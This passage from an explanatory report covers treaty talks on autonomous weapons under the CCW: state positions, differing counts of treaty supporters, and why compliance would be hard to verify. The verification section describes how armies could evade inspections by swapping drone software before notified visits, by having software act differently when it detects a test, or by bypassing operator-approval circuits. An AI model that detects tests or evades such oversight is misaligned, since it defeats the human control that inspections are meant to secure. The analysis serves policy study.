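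The United States also opposed a commitment to binding rules but was more positive about the group's work. In September it praised the new definition and said that the group needed several more years, more sessions and smaller teams of specialists. It wanted the group to clarify how existing law applies to these weapons, and proposed that states voluntarily share how they implement that law. The November mandate is close to this request. The United States has a fair argument that the legal and technical details need more work, since the elements contain little about modified weapons, but more time also suits a government that is trying to field such weapons quickly.

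In a short statement, China welcomed the report, supported developing rules within the Convention, and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept. It did not commit to supporting or opposing a binding treaty.

India also opposed an immediate treaty, saying that it did not want to stigmatise new technology or hamper research, and that states face different threats. Türkiye said the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument. Reuters listed Israel among the opponents in November. Ukraine, which has tested drones that select their own targets, supported a protocol or was willing to accept one, according to LB.ua.

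Supporters of a treaty think the discussion has gone on long enough. Austria said another mandate just to talk would not resolve what the experts had failed to resolve in their last week. Panama suggested that if the group was going to repeat itself, it should meet for no more than five days. The campaign groups argue against delay because armies will be less willing to give up the weapons once they have bought them and trained with them. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate" and complained that observers had been shut out of many of the discussions.

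### How many states want a treaty

Press reports put the number of supporters at anywhere from 42 to 163 states. In September 2025, Brazil read out a joint statement for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 by August 2026. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

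| Date | Number of states | What they supported | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiations based on the draft | Joint statement |
| August 2026 | Over 70, including 66 parties | Negotiations based on the draft | Stop Killer Robots |
| September 2026 | 76, including 70 parties | Moving to negotiations on binding rules | Human Rights Watch |
| October 2026 | 163 | A resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument | ICRC |
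| November 2026 | More than 95 | A treaty | Stop Killer Robots |
| November 2026 | About 100 | Binding rules fairly soon | Reuters |
| November 2026 | Over 100 | A new treaty | The Guardian |

Most of these figures can be correct at once. Support grew during the year, and the last three are probably estimates of the same group. The 163 states come from a larger pool, because every UN member can vote in the First Committee. The Convention has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 do not belong to it and could not have voted in Geneva. Voting for the resolution also commits a government to less, because the resolution is not binding and a state can call for "an instrument" while hoping for a weak one.

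The 70 parties in the September count were 55% of the Convention's members, enough to start negotiations under majority rule. Under consensus, a single party could have blocked negotiations even if the other 127 had supported them.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the Convention. In den Bosch told Reuters in March that some might do so if the Convention's members failed to agree, Le Poidevin reported. States did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without these three would still bind its members and might make the weapons less acceptable. But it would not bind several of the countries most likely to build them, which is why South Africa, though it wants a treaty, has warned against moving the talks. Some European states have also recently left the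 mine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia.

### Whether anyone could check

Even states that agreed on strict rules would have trouble checking whether others followed them. An inspector can count missiles or measure a gun, but looking at a drone does not show whether its software waits for an operator's approval. An army can also change that software in minutes.

Suppose a treaty requires human approval for every attack, and an army has 10,000 drones, 200 of which carry software that attacks without it. Inspectors who could read the software of 150 drones chosen at random would have a good chance of finding at least one of the 200:

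$$1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 95\%$$

But if the inspectors have to give a day's notice, and replacing the software takes 10 minutes a drone, two technicians can replace it on all 200 in under 17 hours. They can put the forbidden version back after the inspectors leave. Testing the drones instead of reading their code would not solve the problem, since software can behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this for years to pass emissions tests.

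States are also unlikely to let inspectors read the code. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the September report requires anyone to share source code or training data. States have a good reason to withhold these beyond commercial secrecy, because an enemy who knew exactly how a drone recognises a tank could design a decoy or a coat of paint to fool it.

The chair's definition avoids part of the difficulty because it covers any weapon that can attack alone, whatever mode it is in. An army cannot escape the rules by promising to leave the autonomous mode off. But it is unclear whether a drone "is capable of" attacking alone if it has the necessary camera and computer but not the program. If it is, the rules cover a huge number of ordinary drones. If it isn't, an army can take its drones out of the category by deleting the program, then reinstall it the night before an attack.

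Hardware is easier to check than software. Investigators could see from the wreckage that the drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contacting an operator. A treaty could require every armed drone to carry a receiver and a separate circuit that blocks the warhead until an operator sends a code. Inspectors could examine the circuit without learning how the drone recognises targets. But jamming would make such a drone useless just when the army most needed it, so soldiers would have a strong reason to bypass the circuit.

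Investigators can also look at what a weapon attacked. If drones without antennas repeatedly hit moving people, it would be hard to deny that they target people. The ICRC's proposed ban would therefore be somewhat easier to enforce than a general duty to exercise judgment, because wreckage doesn't show whether anyone exercised it. A state accused of a violation could offer records showing who approved each attack, but other states would have to trust that nobody had altered them.

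The Convention's protocol on blinding lasers has worked without inspections. Armies had little use for these weapons, so giving them up was easy, and they have largely stayed away from them since 1995. But the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspections either, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous programme after joining it. In Ukraine, an army would gain an advantage by cheating on a rule requiring operator approval, because its drones could keep attacking through jamming while jamming still brought down its enemy's.
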